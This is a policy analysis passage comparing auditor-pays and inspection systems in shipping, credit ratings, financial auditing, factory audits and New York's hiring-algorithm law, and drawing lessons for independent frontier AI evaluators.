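Ship classification is a more encouraging example of inspectors whose clients pay them. Private classification societies such as Lloyd's Register inspect ships for their owners, and many governments rely on the societies for official safety certificates. Insurers usually want a ship to be in class, so its owner needs a society whose certificates insurers trust. Port authorities also inspect foreign ships and can detain dangerous ones. The Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of mainly European maritime authorities, publishes how often ships certified by each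 society are detained for faults linked to the society's work.

Leading societies have also agreed to share a ship's records when its owner changes societies, so the owner cannot escape an overdue repair by switching. The system still sometimes fails. The tanker *Erika* broke up off France in 1999 with a valid certificate, and French courts later convicted RINA, the Italian society that had issued the certificate, over the resulting pollution.

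Boiler inspection has a simpler safeguard, which is that an insurer that passes a dangerous boiler may have to pay for the explosion. Insurance companies have inspected boilers in the United States since the 1860s. Explosions became much rarer over the following century, but better designs and a common engineering code also contributed, so the decline does not show how much the inspectors achieved.

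### Features that separate failures from successes

Private inspection works better when clients gain little by changing inspectors. Chile's vehicle inspection stations became more lenient once drivers could go elsewhere, even though the country had already removed most other conflicts of interest. Having a single inspector for each market, or having a public body assign inspectors, takes away that choice. If clients keep it, their records can be passed to the new inspector, as happens when a ship changes classification society or a manufacturer changes European notified body. A similar rule for AI would require a developer to tell each new evaluator about its earlier evaluations, including any it ended early.

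Supervisors also need to recheck the product itself. Officials in Chile visit inspection centres every week, but they mainly check the machines, cleanliness and signs, and only sometimes follow a car through its inspection. Mexico City had surprise inspections and cameras, but most of its centres still appeared to cheat. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, knew that someone might repeat their measurements, and port officials board ships that classification societies have approved. A regulator that only reviewed an AI evaluator's procedures could miss a false result that it would find by rerunning some of the tests.

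A public authority has to know enough to question the inspectors and be able to act on the answers. The FAA had the legal power to stop the 737 MAX but did not understand MCAS well enough to use it. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They think a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this. Private auditors could do more of the work on company governance, information security and tests that need only ordinary access. The evidence Stein and colleagues present shows how other industries divide the work, but they did not measure which arrangements were most effective.

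Public employment alone does not make an inspector reliable, as Kensington and Chelsea's building control department showed. Inspectors also need protection from the people whose work they check. Boeing's unit members were vulnerable because the company controlled their careers. An embedded AI evaluator employed by an outside organisation is better protected, but the developer can still apply pressure if it can end the placement or restrict what the evaluator sees.

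## Credit rating agencies and financial auditors: the longest record of auditee-pays

Companies that borrow money or sell shares have long paid the rating agencies and accounting firms that check their finances, much as Boeing paid the people who checked its aircraft designs. These firms are the best-studied cases of auditee-pays because researchers can compare decades of ratings and audit opinions with what later happened to the companies.

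### Who paid for ratings

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade debt from AAA, the safest, to D, for debt already in default. A bond graded BBB- or better counts as investment grade. John Moody founded the first agency in 1909 to rate railroad bonds, and investors paid for its ratings. In the 1970s, the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. Brookings' *Credit rating agency reform is incomplete* attributes the change partly to photocopiers, which let investors share ratings without paying for them.

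An issuer could now take its business to a more generous agency. Many investors also had reason to welcome generous ratings, because US regulators used ratings to decide how much capital a bank or insurer had to hold against a bond. A higher rating therefore made the same bond cheaper to own.

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds cannot explain this, because it should have raised both agencies' ratings.

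In a summary of their study of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang and colleagues reported that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category. This lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought it higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that the increase came from the conflict of interest rather than a general change in S&P's methods. The comparison does not show whether S&P had been too strict before 1974 or became too lenient afterwards.

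Returning to investor-paid ratings might not make them stricter. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Investors who must follow capital rules can profit from a risky bond with a safe rating. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays system and points out that higher-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. But an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too high, which could lead a pension fund that may buy only safe bonds to buy risky ones.

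### When a third agency grew

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate ratings until Fitch expanded in the 1990s and 2000s. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used this variation to study how Moody's and S&P responded between 1995 and 2006.

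The two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch's share was larger. When that share was one standard deviation higher (about 14 percentage points), their ratings were 0.19 steps higher on average, equivalent to moving about one firm in five up a step, such as from A- to A. In a stricter comparison that followed the same firms over time, the difference was equivalent to moving about one firm in nine.

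Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition made protecting a good reputation less profitable.

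Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute this result. Like Becker and Milbourn, they measured competition by Fitch's market share, but they found no link with ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had tried to address this problem by predicting Fitch's later growth from its 1995 share alone, so the disagreement is largely about statistical method. Bae, Kang and Wang also cite a study of insurance ratings in which a second agency's arrival made ratings more informative. The effect of another competitor is therefore uncertain, and policymakers cannot assume that it will improve quality.

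Familiarity between an agency and its client may also affect ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer agency relationships had better ratings than comparable firms but no lower default rates. Investors seem to have noticed, since they demanded a discount on those firms' bonds.

### Upward adjustments to mortgage ratings

Agencies made their worst errors on structured products, securities that banks build from pools of loans. *The Credit Rating Crisis* counts more than 11,000 downgrades of AAA securities in 2007 and 2008. Many of the worst cases were collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the income from a pool of loans or bonds into slices called tranches. The safest tranche has first claim on the income, so the other tranches absorb losses first. A bank wants the AAA tranche as large as possible because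 investors will pay more for it.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, compared the size of the AAA tranches that an agency approved for 916 CDOs with the size its own model supported. In a 2009 draft, they reported that 84% of the adjustments enlarged the AAA tranche. On average, the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points, or $121 million for a CDO worth $1 billion. The adjustments were largest for the weakest CDOs. In the fifth with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, those tranches averaged 42.6% of the CDO's value under the model and 69.4% as approved by the agency.

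These adjustments do not seem to reflect information the model left out, which could have justified them. The CDO managers' experience, insurance and other protections did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches met only the agency's default standard for AA. The draft estimates that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed its model and its standards.

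The agencies denied that they had lowered their standards to please issuers, and Griffin and Tang concede that an SEC review of over two million emails found little more than a few embarrassing ones. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) provides stronger evidence of bias by comparing two departments with different financial incentives at the same agency. The department that rated new CDOs made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing CDOs, and the CDOs that benefited from those assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

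Banks had a lot of bargaining power over the agencies. The Congressional Research Service (2021) cites a press report that structured products supplied 53% of Moody's revenue by early 2007, and Brookings notes that a small number of dealers accounted for almost all of those products. Banks could run the agencies' software before asking for a rating. If a bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee and use another agency.

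Agencies also seem to have copied each other's leniency. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that they raised their ratings when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, which is hard to explain by shopping alone. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, however, finds that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded in its sample, so shopping probably played some part too. Requiring every issuer to buy two ratings, one of the remedies in Bolton and colleagues' model, would do little to stop agencies from matching a lenient rival.

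### The board that never assigned a rating

In 2010, Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed an amendment to create a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that would assign a rating agency to each new structured product. According to MPR News' *Franken wants board to monitor credit ratings firms* (2013), the board would have directed business to the agencies with the most accurate ratings. The Senate approved the amendment by a wide majority. Dyess (2015) reports in *Credit Rating Agency Review Board* that Congress removed it from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, after an outcry from the rating industry.

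Congress instead ordered a study. The US Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2020) gives the SEC two years to report on the idea. The SEC must then stop issuers from choosing who rates their structured products, using the Senate's design unless it finds a better one. But it is required to act only as it "determines is necessary or appropriate", which lets it delay.

The SEC's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) appeared in December, five months late. SEC staff wrote it, and the Commission itself expressed no view. According to the law firm Orrick, the report considered having the SEC assign agencies, expanding a programme that gives issuers' data to agencies they have not hired, and changing how agencies are paid. The staff recommended a roundtable on these options. Hamilton (2013) describes how two House committee chairmen then complained that the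 SEC had announced the roundtable before finishing another task from the 2010 law, removing credit ratings from its regulations.

The SEC held the roundtable on 14 May 2013. About six years after the law passed, Brookings found that the SEC had done nothing further about assignment and had not explained why.

Opponents raised several objections:

- The American Securitization Forum, an industry group quoted by CEPR (2013), said that a government board would replace the agencies' independent judgement. CEPR, a think tank that supported the plan, replied that the government already decided which agencies were qualified. A board that assigns an agency also does not have to tell it what rating to give.
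- The SEC might assign an agency that could not understand the product. CEPR (2015) calls this the main substantive argument against the plan, but doubts that a bank should be selling something a professional rater cannot understand.
- Assignment could give work to small agencies with little experience and create new conflicts of interest on the board. Dyess takes these problems seriously but still prefers the board to the existing system.
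- Random assignment removes the reward for doing better work. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, makes this point about AI auditors. A board could answer it by giving more work to accurate agencies, if it had a reliable way to measure accuracy.

Nobody has tested these predictions, because the board was never created. The SEC (2014) did adopt other rules, including one that requires issuers of asset-backed securities to publish the findings of any outside due diligence report, but issuers still choose their rating agency.

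### Enron and the reforms of 2002

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are fair and follow accounting rules. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years. In late 2001 Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits, and it went bankrupt that December.

Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. After Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, Andersen took him off Enron's work.

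Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so by DeAngelo's reasoning Andersen had far more to lose than to gain from a false pass. But the Houston office depended heavily on Enron, and its partners dealt with the company every day.

The effect of the consulting income is less clear. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam's 2002 paper *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a client might fail.

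The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. They can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves. That committee, rather than the company's managers, now hires and pays the auditor. The partners who lead and review an audit must hand over to colleagues after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely.

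The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States and can fine or ban them. Listed companies and securities brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, so an accounting firm cannot choose its inspector or withhold payment. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its staff review parts of selected audits after the auditor has finished, so they check the auditor's evidence rather than repeat the audit.

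### Whether the inspections improve audits

Some governments used to bar the PCAOB from inspecting local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 paper *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* compared these auditors with foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refused inspections may differ in other ways, but Lamoreaux found no similar gap before inspections began.

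More warnings are an improvement only if the clients deserve them. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2017) studied the checks that auditors make on a company's financial controls. When inspectors found more faults in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm later gave more clients a failing opinion, including more of those whose accounts contained errors at the time. This suggests that the firm had become more accurate, not merely more cautious. Audit fees also rose, probably because the auditors did more work.

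In 2024, PCAOB inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 39% of inspected audits, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, the rate was 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem across all audits because the PCAOB selects many of the riskier ones, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the correct opinion.

An accounting firm can also undermine inspections if it learns which audits the PCAOB will review. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, and between 2015 and 2017 some of its senior employees obtained confidential lists of planned inspections. They used the lists to improve the paperwork for those audits before inspectors arrived. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

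The PCAOB is exposed to political pressure even though it is independent of the audit firms. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The provision failed in June, when the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the special procedure Congress was using. In July, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC installed a new chair and several new members in early 2026 and approved a budget of about $362 million for the year, roughly 9% less than in 2025. The PCAOB also postponed a new standard for firms' quality control by a year, to December 2026. An AI counterpart to the PCAOB would face the same political risk.

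### Why four firms dominate and what that does to punishment

Eight large accounting firms dominated auditing in the 1980s. Mergers reduced them to five by 1998, and Andersen's collapse left only Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. These four audit nearly all of the 500 largest listed American companies. A multinational needs an auditor with staff in dozens of countries, and investors and lenders trust a familiar name. Smaller firms also hesitate to take on very large clients because a single lawsuit could ruin them.

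A large company often has fewer than four audit firms to choose from. If it wants to replace its auditor, one of the other three may be disqualified because it does consulting for the company, and another may audit a close competitor.

Andersen's collapse made the authorities more careful about prosecuting large audit firms. In March 2002, the Justice Department charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. Clients left, and the firm had largely stopped auditing by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. Later that year, KPMG admitted that it had helped clients evade tax through illegal shelters. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute KPMG if it paid $456 million and changed its conduct. Prosecutors had good reason to avoid a second collapse, which would have left large companies with only three major auditors to choose from.

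Scholl argues that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business. This limits what an auditor expects to lose if a false pass is exposed, which makes false passes more tempting. Regulators can partly avoid the problem by banning individual partners, because clients can manage without one partner more easily than without a whole firm. AI evaluation may be even more concentrated in some specialities, such as biological risk, so a government would hesitate to close an evaluator there too.

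### What reform did not cure

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. European rules already limited consulting for audit clients, required partners to rotate and put auditors under public supervision. Yet for several years, the *Financial Times* reported, EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the cash.

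EY said that Wirecard had deceived it with an elaborate fraud, but journalists had questioned the company's accounts for years. The German financial regulator responded in 2019 by banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the journalists.

Under pressure from investors, Wirecard then hired KPMG for a special investigation. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it could not verify most of the profits it had examined, and two months later EY refused to approve the latest accounts. Wirecard paid KPMG too, so payment by the client does not always prevent an honest report. But KPMG was investigating specific allegations, and investors were waiting for its findings.

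In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred its German firm from accepting new listed audit clients for two years, though it could keep its existing ones. German law had also limited an auditor's liability for ordinary negligence on a listed company to €4 million, a small fraction of the missing cash, until parliament raised the limit to €16 million in 2021.

### Why most audits are nevertheless sound

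Enron and Wirecard are famous partly because such failures are unusual. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) by Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimates that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year and that only a third of frauds come to light. The estimate is based on Andersen's former clients, which all had to find new auditors in 2002. The extra scrutiny exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Auditing therefore misses a lot of fraud, but most companies' accounts are probably not fraudulent.

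Reputation gives auditors a reason to be careful even where lawsuits are rare. Investors in Japan seldom sued auditors at the time the firm ChuoAoyama failed to stop a large fraud at the cosmetics company Kanebo. Skinner and Srinivasan's 2012 paper *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* found that about a quarter of the firm's clients left after the regulator suspended it for two months in 2006. Larger and faster-growing companies, which probably needed investors' trust more, were more likely to leave. The firm closed the following year. Its clients could see that the regulator had punished it, and they could move to other auditors.

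In the United States, auditors also face lawsuits from investors. When a company sells new shares or bonds, investors can sue the auditor over false statements in the accounts it approved, without proving that the auditor intended to deceive them. The auditor has to show that it investigated properly. The investors know what they paid and what they lost, and thousands of them can share the cost of one lawsuit.

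Rating agencies had less to fear from investor lawsuits than auditors did, because the agencies could claim that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. This may be one reason ratings failed much more widely than audits, although structured products were also harder to assess than ordinary accounts. S&P agreed to pay governments about $1.4 billion in penalties in 2015, and Moody's about $860 million in 2017, long after they had earned the fees for those ratings.

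People harmed by an AI system would find it much harder to sue its evaluator. Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that a competent test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would have withheld the model as a result, and that the attack would have failed without it. It would also have to persuade a court that the evaluator owed a duty to a stranger who had never read its report. Even if the hospital won, an evaluator that is a non-profit with a few dozen staff could pay very little, and the damages from some of the harms evaluators look for would exceed any company's assets.

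Investors in an AI developer could still sue if false safety claims had raised its share price. They would recover their losses on the shares, but the hospital and its patients would get nothing from the case.

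## Clear and strict rules for auditors

Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules, and a court can later decide whether they applied the rules properly. AI evaluators have much less guidance. A standard is unclear if two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same evidence. Leniency is a separate fault, and means that the pass mark is low. The table gives invented standards for an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen.

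| | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The model refuses at least 50 of 100 listed requests | The model refuses all 100 listed requests, however the tester rewords them from a fixed list |
| Unclear | The developer has given some thought to misuse | The developer has removed every serious risk of misuse |

An unclear standard becomes more lenient in practice when developers can choose their auditors. Suppose two auditors assess the same ten models and each passes two. Under a clear standard, they pass the same two. Under an unclear one, they might pass different ones, so four models would get through if every developer could choose the auditor that favoured its model. The auditors would agree only on the six models that both failed, which is fewer than the 6.8 they would agree on, on average, if each passed two models at random.

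### Factory auditors with the same checklist

Clothing and toy brands hire "social auditors" to check whether their suppliers follow rules on wages, working hours, child labour and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an exit was locked. The study used only the kinds of violation that the company said its auditors interpreted the same way everywhere.

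Even so, the number of violations depended on who did the audit and who paid for it. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in recorded violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or an intermediary paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken seven more training courses | About one more |
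| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

If these effects multiply, as the study's model assumes, an all-male team with a returning auditor, paid by the factory, would record about 17% fewer violations than a mixed-gender team with no returning auditor, paid by the brand. Auditors with more years of service also recorded more violations, although each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no detectable difference, so specific training seems to matter more than general education.

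The study compared audits of the same factory at different times, which rules out the possibility that some auditors just visited worse factories. The company said it assigned auditors mainly by language and availability. But nobody rechecked the factories, so the study cannot show which counts were right. Auditors who recorded more violations may have been more thorough or merely harsher.

The effect of payment is small compared with the fall in false passes in Gujarat. Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid for its audit probably had little power to reward a lenient auditor with more work. This fits the view that who chooses the auditor matters more than who pays, though the two settings differ in many other ways.

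Clear and strict standards only help if auditors apply them. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Karachi that auditors certified against SA8000, a respected labour standard, in 2012. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is an early test of mandatory audits for AI. It bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

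The calculation is clear. If a tool selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Auditors make the same comparison between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations of sex and race. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, yet an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and still comply.

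The law's coverage is much less clear. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether any of these conditions applies. If a company says that its managers gave more weight to interviews, outsiders can't check.

For their 2024 paper *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers could not tell whether the other employers had broken the law, used no automated tool, or decided that their tool was exempt, a situation they called "null compliance".

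Nearly all the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results could also have decided that the law did not apply to them and published nothing. In that case, the published audits would make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every auditor was honest.

Auditors had to work out much of the law's meaning themselves. Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and experts for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed. *Auditing Work* concludes that auditors, software vendors and employers defined the law in practice, after industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool.

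In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached that department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

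Two sets of officials therefore reached very different conclusions about the same companies. Some of the difference probably came from effort and expertise. Weak enforcement also gave employers little reason to comply, so New York's experience does not show how much harm the vague definition did by itself. But the vague definition and weak enforcement made each other worse, because the city could not easily prove that an employer who published nothing had broken the law. A law on frontier AI could avoid part of this problem by using facts a regulator can verify, such as a developer's revenue, to define who is covered.

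### What precise rules cost

One disadvantage of precise rules is that, as with outsourced services, rewarding what the buyer can measure draws effort away from what it can't. Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* explains this with a model of a worker who divides effort between several tasks. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends less time teaching creative thinking.

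Suppose an AI evaluator has 20 days and finds every kind of work equally tiring. It earns a bonus of $1,000 for each day it spends on a list of required tests and nothing extra for looking for unlisted dangers. It will spend all 20 days on the list, even if a day of that search would be worth ten times as much to the public. A larger bonus cannot correct this. With a fixed fee, the evaluator loses nothing by dividing its time as the buyer wants. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract for this reason, even when the employer could measure one of the tasks perfectly.

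They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. One team of evaluators could run the required tests under strict rules, and another, paid a fixed salary, could look for anything the tests missed. This separation would also make an audit less likely to turn into a checklist, which Brundage and colleagues list among the main dangers for the new industry.

A company audited under a precise rule also knows exactly what it has to do to pass. Under American accounting practice in the 1990s, a company could generally leave certain partnerships off its balance sheet if outside investors supplied at least 3% of their capital. Enron used such partnerships to hide debts and losses. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official laboratory test and reduce their emissions only during the test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency reported that,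 on the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

AI evaluators can make this kind of gaming harder by keeping some of the test secret. SecureBio holds back a set of tasks and checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks others have seen. It also reports only overall scores, so developers cannot identify particular questions and train a model to answer them. These precautions make the test more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to repeat.

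Rules for AI also become outdated quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind every finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Tests also stop separating dangerous models from harmless ones once every new model gets nearly full marks.

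### Leaving more to the auditor's judgement

The usual answer to these problems is to specify an outcome, such as "the developer has kept the risk of biological misuse low", and let the auditor judge whether the developer has achieved it. The developer then has no detailed wording to exploit, and the auditor can adopt new tests without waiting for someone to revise the standard.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis's 2011 paper *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* describes experiments in which experienced finance executives decided how to report a lease. They were less likely to choose the more flattering treatment under a general principle than under a precise rule. One likely reason is that a precise rule protects a manager who follows its wording, whereas a regulator can challenge a judgement made under a general principle. In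 New York, employers had little reason to fear such a challenge.

Auditors' verdicts are usually less consistent when they depend on judgement. Short and colleagues cite several studies in which government inspectors differed considerably in how they applied the same rules. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that when outsiders review a developer's whole argument that a model is safe, their conclusions depend partly on their expertise and methods. Verdicts probably become even less consistent as evaluations become broader. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary more as a test expands from one model to a larger system or several AI agents working together.

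Detailed rules do not always produce more agreement. John and Valerie Braithwaite compared nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States in their 1995 paper *The Politics of Legalism*. Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards, such as whether residents had privacy, while American inspectors applied many hundreds of specific rules. The Australian ratings were more consistent. The American inspectors had too many rules to check them all, and different inspectors concentrated on different ones. A short list of outcomes may be clearer in practice than a long list of precise requirements, provided inspectors are well trained and discuss difficult cases.

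The people who run an audit system can measure its consistency by having two teams judge the same evidence separately. An oversight body could publish how often the teams agreed. If they often disagreed, the body could rewrite the standard or improve the training. Agreement would not prove that the teams were right, since both might overlook the same danger.

### Standards for frontier AI

The guidance that the Frontier Model Forum (2025) published in August describes what its member developers do or have considered doing "where appropriate". It is neither clear nor strict. The Forum did not intend it as a standard, and a developer that followed none of it would not break any rule. It is more useful as a manual. For example, it suggests that outsiders repeat tests with surprising results or scores close to a danger threshold, and check whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking ability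 or only skill at puzzles.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), is firmer. SecureBio, which helped develop it, says it sets requirements for access and resources, conflicts of interest, the evaluator's control of its analysis, open methods and the protection of sensitive information.

Some of SecureBio's commitments under these headings are clear enough for anyone with the contract to check. It accepts no funding that depends on the results, and developers may not redact a report to hide poor performance. It is harder to determine whether an evaluator had enough access. When SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report, which helps careful readers but does not stop the developer from releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, although SecureBio's test had been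 far shorter than AEF-1 says is often necessary.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the rules on conflicts of interest are too lenient. He objects that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that evaluators owned by a competitor of the developer must disclose this, but no rule expressly bars the competitor from controlling them. Evaluators' donors may also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

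A cooling-off period, meaning a fixed minimum time between working for a developer and auditing it, would close some of these gaps. Brundage and colleagues recommend one for moves in both directions. Bak-Coleman also objects that a developer can influence an evaluator by offering or withholding future access. This is harder to address, because a standard that binds only evaluators cannot require a developer to invite them back.

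The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), covers evaluators who work inside developers and has more than 100 signatories. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other "significant commercial business" with them. Accenture, which helps Anthropic promote its products, would probably fail that condition as an evaluator of Anthropic, but "significant" is open to interpretation. The letter also asks developers to embed several organisations and let them report their disagreements, which would give readers some idea of how consistent the evaluators' judgements are.

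Government institutes have focused on making reports easier to compare. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators explain the purpose of a test and whether it represents an ordinary user, an expert or someone with malicious intent. Members of the international network of AI institutes have also discussed a common template for reports. UK AISI, the British institute, lists as an open question how flexible the template should be, because evaluations vary widely. A common template would make missing information easier to notice, but it would not determine what counts as a pass.

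Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

1. At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
2. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and can draw conclusions about risks across the company. They recommend this as the next goal for the leading developers.
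3. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less on trust and can reach firmer conclusions about the company's systems and procedures, but cannot completely exclude serious deception.
4. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company deceived it about anything important.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The levels would make audit reports clearer, because readers could see how much the auditor had relied on the developer's honesty. Choosing between levels would still require judgement, because AAL-1 and AAL-2 differ partly in how much access the auditor has and how much it takes on trust.

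A high assurance level also does not mean the standard was strict. An auditor at AAL-4 could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer had kept a very weak promise. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check developers against regulations and industry best practices as well as their own policies. Where there are no regulations or settled best practices, the audit depends mostly on the developer's own promises, so a developer could make it easier to pass by promising less.

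## How soon an auditor's errors come to light

An auditor can reach the wrong verdict even when the standard is clear and strict, and the damage depends partly on how soon someone notices. The developer needs findings early enough to change a decision, such as whether to release a model. The auditor, or whoever oversees it, needs evidence of whether its verdict was right. An evaluator could warn a developer a month before release and still never learn whether the danger it reported was real.

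### What delay does to deterrence

In the earlier invented example, honestly reporting a failure costs the auditor $10 million on average, and being caught in a false pass would cost it $100 million. If the chance of being caught is 15% and the punishment is immediate, a false pass has an expected cost of $15 million, so the auditor does better by reporting honestly. If the punishment comes ten years later, the auditor will discount it just as it discounts future profits. At 10% a year, the expected cost falls to about $5.8 million in today's money, which makes the false pass more profitable than honest reporting.

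| Punishment comes after | Expected cost of a false pass today | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | $15.0m | 10% |
| One year | $13.6m | 11% |
| Five years | $9.3m | 16% |
| Ten years | $5.8m | 26% |

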